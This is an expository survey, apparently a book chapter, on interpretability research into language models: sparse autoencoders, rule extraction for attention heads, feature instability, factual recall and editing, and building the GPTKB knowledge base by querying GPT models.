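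Model size alone did not determine whether decompilation succeeded in the range that Huang and colleagues tested. For the task of copying strings without repeated tokens, decompilation succeeded on a two-layer model with one head per layer and failed on a four-layer model with four heads per layer. When the task was to copy such strings backwards, it succeeded on a four-layer model and failed on a two-layer model with more heads. This is evidence that scale is not the only obstacle to extraction, since the method failed on tiny networks and succeeded on a translation of 16 million lines. The results are only weak evidence about models with a trillion weights, which are some 300,000 times larger than the largest of these transformers.

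Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data cover so many things, from grammar to facts about the world. They also worked with a position encoding that most current language models no longer use. They think a language model is more likely to contain short programs for particular algorithmic tasks, and they point to induction heads, which work the same way as the copying program they extracted. They have not yet tried to extract such a program from a language model.

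## Finding features and rules inside language models

Programs recovered from small transformers are readable because their variables stand for tokens, positions or quantities computed from them. An ordinary language model has no such list of variables, and because of superposition, its individual units can rarely be used as one. Researchers most often look for readable variables with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If those features have clear meanings, they can be used as the conditions in rules.

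### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE on activations recorded at one place in a language model, such as the residual stream after a given layer, while the model reads a large amount of text. The language model itself stays fixed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the SAE's two parts as follows, where x is an activation vector:

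f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It computes f, a list with one number for each feature in the dictionary, and the function σ (ReLU in the original design) sets negative numbers to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the decoder multiplies every direction by that feature's activation and adds up the results. The two b terms are biases. Training adjusts all these weights to minimise

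L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which in the original design is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ. Without this penalty, the SAE could reconstruct every vector by mixing hundreds of features, and the individual features would not have to be interpretable.

Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120° apart. The encoder uses the same directions and no biases. For the activation (2, 0.2), the encoder's totals are 2, −0.83 and −1.17, and ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), so the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 and the loss is 0.24.

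Giving the first feature an activation of 1.95 would lower the loss slightly, to 0.2375, because the squared error would rise to 0.0425 but the penalty would fall to 0.195. Training with the penalty therefore makes the SAE understate how strongly features are present. Newer designs avoid this. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero.

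Dictionaries usually have many more features than the space they describe has dimensions. The residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs on it with 768 to 98,304 features, of which about 40 are active on a typical token.

### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers usually run the language model over a large body of text, collect the passages on which the feature is most active and ask another language model what those passages have in common. They can test the resulting label by asking a model to predict from it which new passages activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for SAEs with 32,768 features, using 100 active and 100 inactive passages per feature. The labels scored 0.72 on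 average, where guessing would score about 0.5, and a quarter scored below 0.62.

A feature's automatic label can be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" but picks out Italian subjects. Given two random examples, one Italian and one not, it is more active on the Italian one 98.9 per cent of the time.

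Perhaps more often, the label fits the examples but is too broad. Another feature in the same model was labeled "mentions of living rooms" and scored 0.99 on English sentences. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations (0.5 is chance), and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Similarly, a feature that seems to track reasoning may track a word. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) contrast "Please wait by the entrance", which contains a typical backtracking cue but does not backtrack, with a sentence about a blocked route, which describes a change of plan without the cue.

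These mistakes arise because the labelling model is given only the feature's strongest activations. This small, selected sample includes no cases where the feature is inactive even though its supposed meaning is present, and it doesn't show the feature's effects. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that such a label cannot specify how the model's computation would change if the feature were switched off. The label is an encoding map in the sense of Odense and d'Avila Garcez, chosen by a language model from a handful of examples, and it needs the same justification as any other encoding map.

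### Deriving rules for an attention head

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to replace such summaries with explicit conditions. The group includes all three creators of Transformer Programs, but here they studied GPT-2 small, which was not designed to be readable. They took an existing SAE for the model's residual stream and trained a new one on the output of each attention head. A rule specifies which input features turn a given output feature on or off.

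At position t, a head outputs a weighted mixture of information from that position and the earlier ones:

y_t = Σᵢ a(t, i) W_V x_i

Here x_i is the vector at position i, a(t, i) is the attention that position t pays to it, and the matrix W_V determines what the head copies. An output feature with encoder direction u reads the result by taking the dot product u · y_t. The SAE writes each x_i as a sum of feature directions d_k multiplied by their activations f_k(x_i), apart from a reconstruction error that Friedman and colleagues leave out. Substituting this sum gives

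u · y_t = Σᵢ Σₖ a(t, i) f_k(x_i) value(k), where value(k) = u · (W_V d_k)

The value score depends only on the weights. Attention to a position where input feature k is active promotes the output feature if the score is positive and suppresses it if the score is negative.

The amount of attention depends on the dot product of W_Q x_t and W_K x_i, where W_Q and W_K are two more of the head's weight matrices. Substituting the feature sums for both vectors turns it into

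Σ_q Σₖ f_q(x_t) f_k(x_i) attention(q, k), where attention(q, k) = (W_Q d_q) · (W_K d_k)

The query feature q is at the current position, and the key feature k is at the position receiving attention. The head computes this total for every position, exponentiates each total and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the attention weights add up to 1. Huang and colleagues expand attention in much the same way when they translate transformers into RASP, but they use tokens and positions instead of SAE features.

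A skip-gram rule results when a key feature has a high value score and also a high attention score with some query feature. In the paper's schematic example, "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", the head promotes "English" when the current word is "speaks" and a Canadian city occurs earlier. In a real example, a first-layer output feature responds to "then" after an earlier "If". The value score of "If" is 0.139 and its attention score with "then" is 0.132, and this single pair explains most of the feature's behaviour. Another first-layer feature responds to "vehicle", "vehicles" or "truck" followed by words such as "sober" or "cruise", so its rule needs a list of alternatives.

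An absence rule describes what prevents a feature from turning on. For example, one output feature is normally active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". The value score of "://" is 0.119, and its attention score with "com" is 0.079. The word "twitter" can keep the feature off because it has a higher attention score, 0.097, and a value score of −0.007.

Suppose that all these input features have an activation of 10 and that no other position matters. Without "twitter", all of the head's attention goes to "://", and the output feature's reading is 10 × 0.119 = 1.19. With "twitter" present, the two attention totals are 7.9 and 9.7, which give "://" about 14 per cent of the attention and "twitter" 86 per cent. The reading drops to 0.14 × 1.19 − 0.86 × 0.07, or about 0.11. The feature turns off mainly because "twitter" draws attention away from "://", and the negative value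 score contributes little.

Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. Friedman and colleagues show a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times. A head can count occurrences by using the start marker as a unit, as the program for nested brackets does. If each occurrence attracts as much attention as the marker, one "games" receives half of the attention, two receive two thirds and four receive four fifths. An output feature with a suitable bias then turns on only above a certain count. A similar effect can occur when one pattern promotes a feature and another suppresses it, with the more frequent pattern determining the result.

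Neither absence rules nor counting rules are easy to discover from the passages that activate a feature most strongly. For example, web addresses containing "twitter" would never appear among the strongest examples of the web-address feature, so a label based on those examples would omit the exception.

### Choosing among 604 million pairs

Any of the input dictionary's 24,576 features can be the query or the key, so each output feature has 24,576², or about 604 million, candidate pairs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the dictionary size, reaching 17 billion with 131,072 features and a trillion with a million features. Kantamneni and colleagues used dictionaries of the two larger sizes for Gemma 2 9B.

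Friedman and colleagues use a simple heuristic to reduce the number of pairs. They keep the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each of them, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. This leaves 10,000 pairs, or about one in 60,000. They then rank these pairs either by multiplying the two scores, which requires only the weights, or by using a small set of example texts to estimate how strongly each pair affects the output feature.

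The heuristic assumes that the features which attract attention are also the ones whose content matters, though Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be. For example, if an output feature fires whenever the previous word is an adjective, the head attends to that word because of its position but copies information about its meaning, so no single key feature has both a high attention score and a high value score. Keeping only the highest value scores also excludes every feature that suppresses the output, so they have to look for absence rules separately.

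They tested the skip-gram rules on 100 output features from each head. The rules predict that an output feature is active if, for at least one selected pair, the query feature is active at the current position and the key feature is active there or earlier. Precision is the share of these predictions that are right, and recall is the share of actual activations that the rules predict. By both measures, the rules approximated the output features fairly well, and including more pairs improved the approximation. Ranking pairs with example texts gave higher recall from fewer pairs than ranking by weights, but lower precision. According to the paper's abstract, around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well.

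The rules were less accurate in higher layers and needed more pairs there. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the SAE features themselves may be the cause. The rules also get harder to interpret with depth. In the first layer, an input feature corresponds closely to particular tokens, so an "If … then" rule can be read directly. In later layers, the input features depend on earlier attention heads and MLP layers, and one has to either describe those as well or ignore them. The output feature has no formal description in any layer, so the conclusion of each rule is only that a numbered feature turns on. A reader still has to inspect examples to learn what that feature means.

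The test was also easier than predicting activations in ordinary text. For each feature, half of the examples were the passages with the highest activations, and the other half were random passages on which the feature was inactive. The test left out weak and moderate activations and included few passages that resembled the high-activation ones without activating the feature.

This matters most for precision. Suppose a feature is active on one input in 100, and a rule catches every active case but also fires on 2 per cent of inactive ones. On a balanced test with 100 inputs of each kind, the rule makes 100 correct predictions and two false ones, a precision of 98 per cent. On 10,000 ordinary inputs, it makes 100 correct predictions and 198 false ones, a precision of 34 per cent. The scoring also distorts the results by giving a precision of 1 to rules that never predict an activation. Friedman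 and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the way they selected examples is a limitation, and that reducing activations to "on" and "off" discards information.

The paper's figures for absence rules are inconsistent. For the first layer, the abstract reports such rules in over a fourth of features, while the introduction reports them in over a third of skip-gram features. The results section reports a suppressing key, called a distractor, for the majority of skip-gram features, without limiting this to one layer. A chart in the appendix shows the share rising with depth, so a low first-layer figure is compatible with a majority overall, but this does not explain the difference between the two first-layer figures. The appendix also selects the main pair by the product of its scores, whereas the results section selects the key first and then the query, which could change the count.

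The evidence that distractors have an effect is better. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the examples that contain a skip-gram pattern also contain its distractor, and the output feature is less active on those with the distractor. When Friedman and colleagues inserted one to four copies of the distracting word at the beginning of texts, the activation of first-layer features fell further with each copy.

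Even if every rule were accurate, the description would be long. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and each head's SAE has 2,048 features, which makes 294,912 output features. At 100 rules each, they would need about 29 million rules, not counting any for the MLP layers. The whole model has only about 124 million parameters.

### Whether another dictionary gives the same features

If retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) changes its features, rules written in terms of those features change too. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, so that the two differed only in their random initialization. They then matched the features of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, maximizing the average cosine similarity each time. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both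 similarities were at least 0.7.

By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 features each for one layer of Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of them. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features each, shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these features were interpretable, so a single SAE lacks meaningful features that another would contain.

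The language model stayed the same throughout this experiment, so all the variation came from the extraction tool, and its extent depends on how the tool is designed and trained. Longer training increased the overlap in features, while larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with the original sparsity penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent of features in common.

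*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this problem. Across several models and types of SAE, the features that reappear in independent training runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording.

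They also found that unstable features can reflect a stable structure. Suppose a model uses a plane in its activation space, and no direction in that plane is special. One SAE may describe the plane with one pair of axes, and another with a pair rotated by 45°. The individual features don't match, but both pairs describe the same plane. Only the plane is reproducible, so a rule that names one axis depends on which axes the SAE happened to learn. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that SAEs can behave alike without having reproducible features.

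The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. Of the 1,536 features in an SAE for GPT-2 small, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 features.

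To test whether features can be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first one. It described 49,152 features as combinations of 2,304 simpler ones, using about four for each. The feature for Albert Einstein split into components such as science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time. The decomposition explains only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions.

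The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each represents a blue square with two activations of 1, which total 2. A single "blue square" feature, also of length 1 and pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the same vector with one activation of √2, or about 1.41. Three colours and three shapes need only six basic features, but an SAE with room for nine can reduce the penalty by giving each combination its own feature. Rules written with the six basic features would look different from rules written with the nine combined ones, even though both describe the same model.

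### Features with holes in them

If one concept implies another, the penalty can produce features with arbitrary exceptions. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with four artificial features whose directions were perpendicular to one another. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four exactly. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the SAE represented the pair with one combined feature and switched off its feature for the first concept whenever the second was present. This lowers the penalty for the same reason as in the blue square example.

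They found the same effect in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE feature seems to detect words that start with S, but it doesn't activate on "short", which has its own feature. The "short" feature points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the main feature does. But it is about five times as active on "short" as the main feature usually is, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Removing that component eliminated the "short" feature's effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, which confirms that the feature had absorbed the information.

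Chanin and colleagues detected absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, several hundred of them, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not eliminate it. This matters for rule extraction because an exception in a rule may come from the SAE instead of the model. For example, "starts with S, except 'short'" accurately describes the SAE's feature, but the model still represents "short" as starting with S. Friedman and colleagues noted that their rule about web addresses without "twitter" resembles the splits that Chanin and colleagues describe. They showed how "twitter" draws attention away in the model, but an SAE still defines the output feature whose activation drops.

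### What the dictionary leaves out

SAEs never reconstruct activations perfectly. Leask and colleagues measured how this affects GPT-2 small by replacing one layer's activations with SAE reconstructions. In the last column below, 100 per cent means that the model predicts text as well as it does with the original activations, and 0 per cent means that it predicts text as badly as it does with zeros in their place.

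| Features in the dictionary | Active at once, on average | Mean squared error | Prediction quality recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 97.8% |

A dictionary 64 times as large cuts the error by more than half, but a good part of it remains. The 2.2 per cent gap is also for a single layer, and a high percentage is easy to reach because the comparison is with zeros, which are a very poor replacement.

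In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90 per cent of its size, so the error isn't random noise. Larger SAEs mostly have high error on the same passages as smaller ones, which suggests that adding features won't remove all of the error. The rules for attention heads use only the features, so they can't account for anything the model does with the error.

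Good features should also be useful in practice. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 tasks that involved telling two kinds of text apart, such as front-page headlines and other headlines. They trained classifiers on SAE features from Gemma 2 9B and compared them with five standard methods applied directly to the activations. SAEs might be expected to help most when examples are scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

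SAE classifiers didn't help on average in any of these conditions. Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best method for each task, both with and without SAE classifiers among the options. With plenty of data, an SAE classifier was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average result on the test data. They also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, as the living-room feature did with French.

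In one comparison, much of the apparent benefit of SAEs came from a weak baseline. The SAE classifiers won on 2.2 per cent of tasks when they used features from only the last token, and on 19.6 per cent when they used features from every token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the baseline use every token too, the SAE classifiers' share fell to 8.7 per cent. The researchers also used SAE features to find that a standard grammar data set contained many wrong labels and that the AI-written texts in another data set tended to end with a full stop, but they could find the same problems with ordinary classifiers.

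These results don't rule out SAE features as the vocabulary of a symbolic description, because such a description doesn't need to be the best classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues say that classification is only a stand-in for usefulness and that even a model's true features might offer only a small advantage. But a feature that is supposed to stand for a concept should at least identify it reliably, and on most tasks a direct classifier identified the concept better.

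### Explaining features without top examples

Newer work tries to correct the labels by examining the model instead of passages of text. Liu and Deng use the SAE's weights, comparing a feature's encoder direction with the vectors of all input tokens to see which tokens would activate it. They also compare its decoder direction with the model's output weights to see which tokens it makes more likely. They count a feature as semantic if the ten tokens whose likelihood it raises most are similar in spelling and meaning, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens.

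By the output test, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B are semantic on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none are in the early layers and more than half are in the last. By the input test, many features are semantic in the early layers, but hardly any are after the first third of the model. These percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer of each model, but the pattern across layers changed little when they used other thresholds.

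They then checked whether the predicted effects occurred. For each of 100 semantic features per layer, they switched the feature off on the text that activated it most and measured the change in the score of the token it promotes most. They compared this change with the effect of switching off a non-semantic feature of similar size that was active at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer. Typical changes ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

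This is stronger evidence than a summary of examples because it links a feature to a testable consequence, but it covers only features that correspond to particular tokens. Many other features may do something else, such as direct attention in the next layer. Liu and Deng also trace how each feature enters that layer's queries and keys. Friedman and colleagues use the attention score, which is computed from queries and keys, so the two approaches could be combined.

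In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain features directly. They add a feature's decoder direction to the activations of a Gemma 3 model while it reads a fixed request for an explanation. They then train the later layers to produce the right label, using up to 48,000 features whose existing labels had passed a quality check. After training, the model can explain new features without example passages.

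For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the new explanations agreed with the existing labels for 52 per cent of features in a broad test set and 56 per cent in one with stricter quality requirements. Without the training, agreement was below 3 per cent. Even with the training, agreement was much lower in smaller models and later layers, at about 4 per cent in the worst case. In some disagreements, the new explanation was better. One feature was active on the word "forever" in every example, and its old label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model's explanation was "forever".

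Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the old labels cannot show that an explanation is correct, because those labels came from top-activating passages. A model trained on the labels may learn their mistakes. The output is also an English phrase with no defined truth conditions, so it would have to be translated further before it could appear in a rule.

Ordinary SAEs reconstruct the activation at each token, which rewards them for recording spelling and formatting. Wang and colleagues instead trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, using Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B. In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8 per cent stood for a concept that couldn't be reduced to a surface pattern, compared with 17.2 per cent for an ordinary SAE. After they removed the words that usually signal backtracking from texts that contained it, the features learned from averages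 still detected 66 per cent of the cases, while ordinary SAEs detected less than 5 per cent.

Such features may suit statements about a passage's topic or the kind of reasoning in it, but they are less suitable for rules about attention heads because averaging discards token order. For example, "If … then" and "then … if" can have nearly the same average, but a skip-gram rule has to distinguish them.

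## Extracting facts from language models

Many uses of a language model depend more on facts than on rules about its features. Facts can be written as triples, such as (*Space Needle*, located in, Seattle). Researchers have looked for facts in the model's weights and activations, and have also prompted the model to state them.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answer: "Apple"). They blocked attention between chosen positions, a few layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell.

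Recall begins at the last token of the subject, here "Music". The early MLP layers add information to the residual stream at that position until the vector holds many facts about the company, whether or not they are needed to complete the sentence. Geva and colleagues call this enrichment. Meanwhile, attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the final position. In later layers, attention heads at the final position copy the attribute that fits the relation from the enriched vector.

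In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found that the last step involves several mechanisms whose effects add up. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads raise the scores of many countries, because the next word should be a country. Others raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Rome" and "Italy". The model answers "Italy" because both groups raise its score. The medium-sized models that do addition by combining heuristics seem to reach their answers in a similar way.

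### Locating a fact and changing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find the activations that matter for recalling a fact. They first ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all its activations. They then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's token vectors, which made "Seattle" much less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved vector at one position and layer, and recorded how much of the lost probability came back.

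On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last subject token, in the fifteenth of 48 layers, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the outputs of several neighbouring MLP layers at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model store the facts.

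Their editing method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix W of one MLP layer as a memory. The key k is the vector of activations that enters the matrix at the last subject token, and the value Wk is what the layer adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" and then change the matrix to

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

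Here k* is the key for the Space Needle, and C records how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. If C is the identity matrix and k* has length 1, the output for any other key k shifts by (v* − Wk*) multiplied by the overlap k* · k, so a subject whose key has an overlap of 0.6 gets 60 per cent of the change and one with a perpendicular key gets none. C reduces these side effects by weakening the edit along directions common to many keys.

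ROME worked well in its original tests. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this success confirmed that causal tracing had found where the facts were stored. For many facts, it compared the strength of the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there, and found the two almost unrelated. An edit could succeed in a layer where tracing had found little, and knowing which layer was edited predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

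A fact in a transformer need not have one natural location. Each layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so an edit can override a fact without changing the weights that originally supplied it. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved that a shallow transformer can store facts in either its attention matrices or its MLP layer, with a capacity that grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters.

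Edits are less reliable than early tests suggested. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that editing methods succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time under realistic conditions, compared with the 96.8 per cent reported earlier. One reason is that the earlier tests gave the model the correct preceding tokens as it produced each answer, so a mistake in one token couldn't affect the next. When edits were made one after another, the methods failed badly after only 1,000. Even a successful edit shows only that a set of weights can control an answer, so someone who wants a list of what the model knows still has to extract the facts.

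### Reading a relation with a linear map

Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023) came closer to reading facts from activations in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They asked whether a simple formula could replace everything the model does between the enriched subject and the answer:

o ≈ W_r s + b_r

The vector s is the subject's activation in a middle layer, o is the final vector from which the model predicts the object, and the matrix W_r and vector b_r belong to one relation, such as "plays the instrument". To find W_r and b_r, the researchers ran the model on a few examples and calculated how small changes in s would change o. They averaged the results to get a map they could apply to new subjects. If the map works, applying it to the vector for Miles Davis gives "trumpet" without running the later layers.

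In GPT-J, the formula's fidelity exceeded 60 per cent for just under half of the 47 relations tested. For others, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear map came close to matching the model. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so each W_r contains almost 17 million numbers. The map can therefore be used to generate triples, but it is no easier to read than the layers it replaces.

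Frequency in the training data partly explains why linear maps work better for some relations than others. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that the maps worked consistently once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times in the training data of OLMo 7B, or 2,000 times for GPT-J. Linear maps are therefore least likely to recover rare facts, which are the hardest to find in other sources.

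The maps may also be less specific than their names. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that applied each map to the subjects of every other relation. A map fitted to capital cities and their countries could also give the country of a dish, so it had captured something like "the country associated with this", which is broader than "is the capital of".

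### Why the lookup resisted explanation

None of this shows how the MLP layers get from a name to a fact. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work this out neuron by neuron. They studied a narrow task in which Pythia 2.8B has to identify whether each of about 1,500 athletes plays basketball, baseball or American football.

The first two layers combine the tokens of a name, and the next few MLP layers look up the sport. A linear classifier can then read the sport from the residual stream at the last token of the name, and a later attention head passes it on. The researchers found that the lookup was spread over many neurons in several layers, with each neuron helping to recall facts about many athletes. Their tests contradicted the simple hypothesis that each neuron recognises particular full names, turning on only when it detects both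 "Michael" and "Jordan", for example, and then adds the right sport. They did not find a satisfactory explanation of the lookup's intermediate steps.

Nanda and colleagues suggest that when a network looks up a fact, there may be no meaningful intermediate results to find. Addition has them, such as the carry, because the same steps work for every input. But nothing about the names "Michael" and "Jordan" implies basketball, so a network that has memorised the answer can use any arrangement of neurons whose contributions add up to it. The researchers therefore proposed treating the lookup as a single step with a readable input and output.

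This is a smaller setback for knowledge extraction than for understanding every neuron, because a table of athletes and their sports would describe the lookup completely, and no rule could make it much shorter. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) does the reverse of extraction and calculates the weights of an MLP layer from a given list of facts. In one-layer transformers, the calculated layer can replace the whole original MLP layer to change the facts the model uses. For an ordinary language model, nobody starts with such a list, and the most practical way to get one is to ask the model questions.

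### Early attempts to question models

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) proposed treating a language model as a store of facts. The paper's test, LAMA, turned existing triples into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ____." The best model tested, BERT-large, ranked the right word first for about a third of the facts drawn from Wikidata, a large public database that volunteers maintain.

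That result depended on the wording. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang and colleagues (2020) raised a BERT model's score from 31.1 to 39.6 per cent by searching for better phrasings and combining them. The model hadn't changed, so the first figure was a lower bound on what could be extracted from it. Larger models yielded more facts. But in *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on facts from Wikidata, and none reached a precision above 90 per cent.

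Such tests can check only the facts that researchers thought to include. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West and colleagues (2022) instead had GPT-3 generate triples of common-sense knowledge about everyday events, for example that someone who misses a bus may be late. GPT-3 produced about 6.5 million triples. A second model, trained on human judgements, removed the doubtful ones, leaving a collection larger and more accurate than one that people had written. The filtering also made the collection a less faithful record of what GPT-3 generates, since the discarded triples were its output too.

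### How GPTKB collects triples

In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to general knowledge on a much larger scale. They built a knowledge base called GPTKB from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini without outside sources.

The process starts with one seed entity, Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined linked documents before the computer age. The model is prompted to list all the facts it can about him as triples. The prompt's suggested number is 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for others. If the model has no knowledge of the subject, it should return an empty list. One of the resulting triples connects Bush with MIT.

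A second prompt asks the model which objects in the triples are named entities, such as MIT, rather than dates or descriptive phrases. Early versions without this filter drifted into translations and other facts about words. Every new entity joins a queue and becomes the subject of its own request, so the search spreads outwards one layer at a time. The search reached Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three. Hu and colleagues stopped it after ten layers, when they had asked about 5.8 million entities and received facts about 2.9 million.

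The last stage consolidates the results. The model had used 788,000 different names for relations, including "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf" for the same one. An algorithm goes through the names from the most to the least frequent and compares each with all the more frequent ones. It merges a name with the most similar of these if their similarity, measured on vectors that represent the names, is above a threshold:

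threshold = 1.4 × log(frequency of this name) / log(frequency of the commonest name)

The similarity threshold for merging names stays between 0.75 and 0.95 and is lower for rarer names. If the most common name occurs three million times, a name that occurs 20,000 times needs a similarity above 0.93, while one that occurs 1,000 times needs only 0.75. The same procedure groups the classes that entities belong to, such as "film" and "company". A further step merges entries for people if they have the same birth date, similar names and at least 30 per cent identical triples.

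Consolidation left 567,000 relations and many duplicates. The river Elbe, for example, had five entries, three of which gave its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km. Merging can also create errors. In a later version, merging combined "founder" with "founder of", which reversed the meaning of some triples.

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe that later version in *GPTKB v1.5*, for which they ran the process on GPT-4.1, a stronger OpenAI model. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) changed how the process identifies entities. Each entity now has a short description, and whenever a name comes up, the model receives the triple it came from and a list of similar entities already in the collection. The model then decides whether the name refers to one of them. This keeps the city of Munich separate from the 2005 film *Munich*, which earlier versions could confuse.

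*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), which describes the new version's method, attributes duplicates and mix-ups to language models' lack of entity representations. The work on enrichment makes this doubtful for activations, since a subject's vector can hold many facts about one particular entity. But a triple in the model's output identifies an entity only by name, which may be ambiguous.

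### How many of the triples are wrong

To estimate accuracy, the researchers took random samples of about 1,000 triples from each version. A program searched the web for each triple, and another language model judged whether the results supported it. The number of wrong triples in this table is the share judged false or implausible multiplied by the total:

| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
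| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost of using the model | $3,500 | $14,136 | not given |
| True | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Plausible but unconfirmed | 61% | 5% | 5.5% |
| False or implausible | 8% | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Implied wrong triples | 8.1 million | 19.5 million | 0.65 million |
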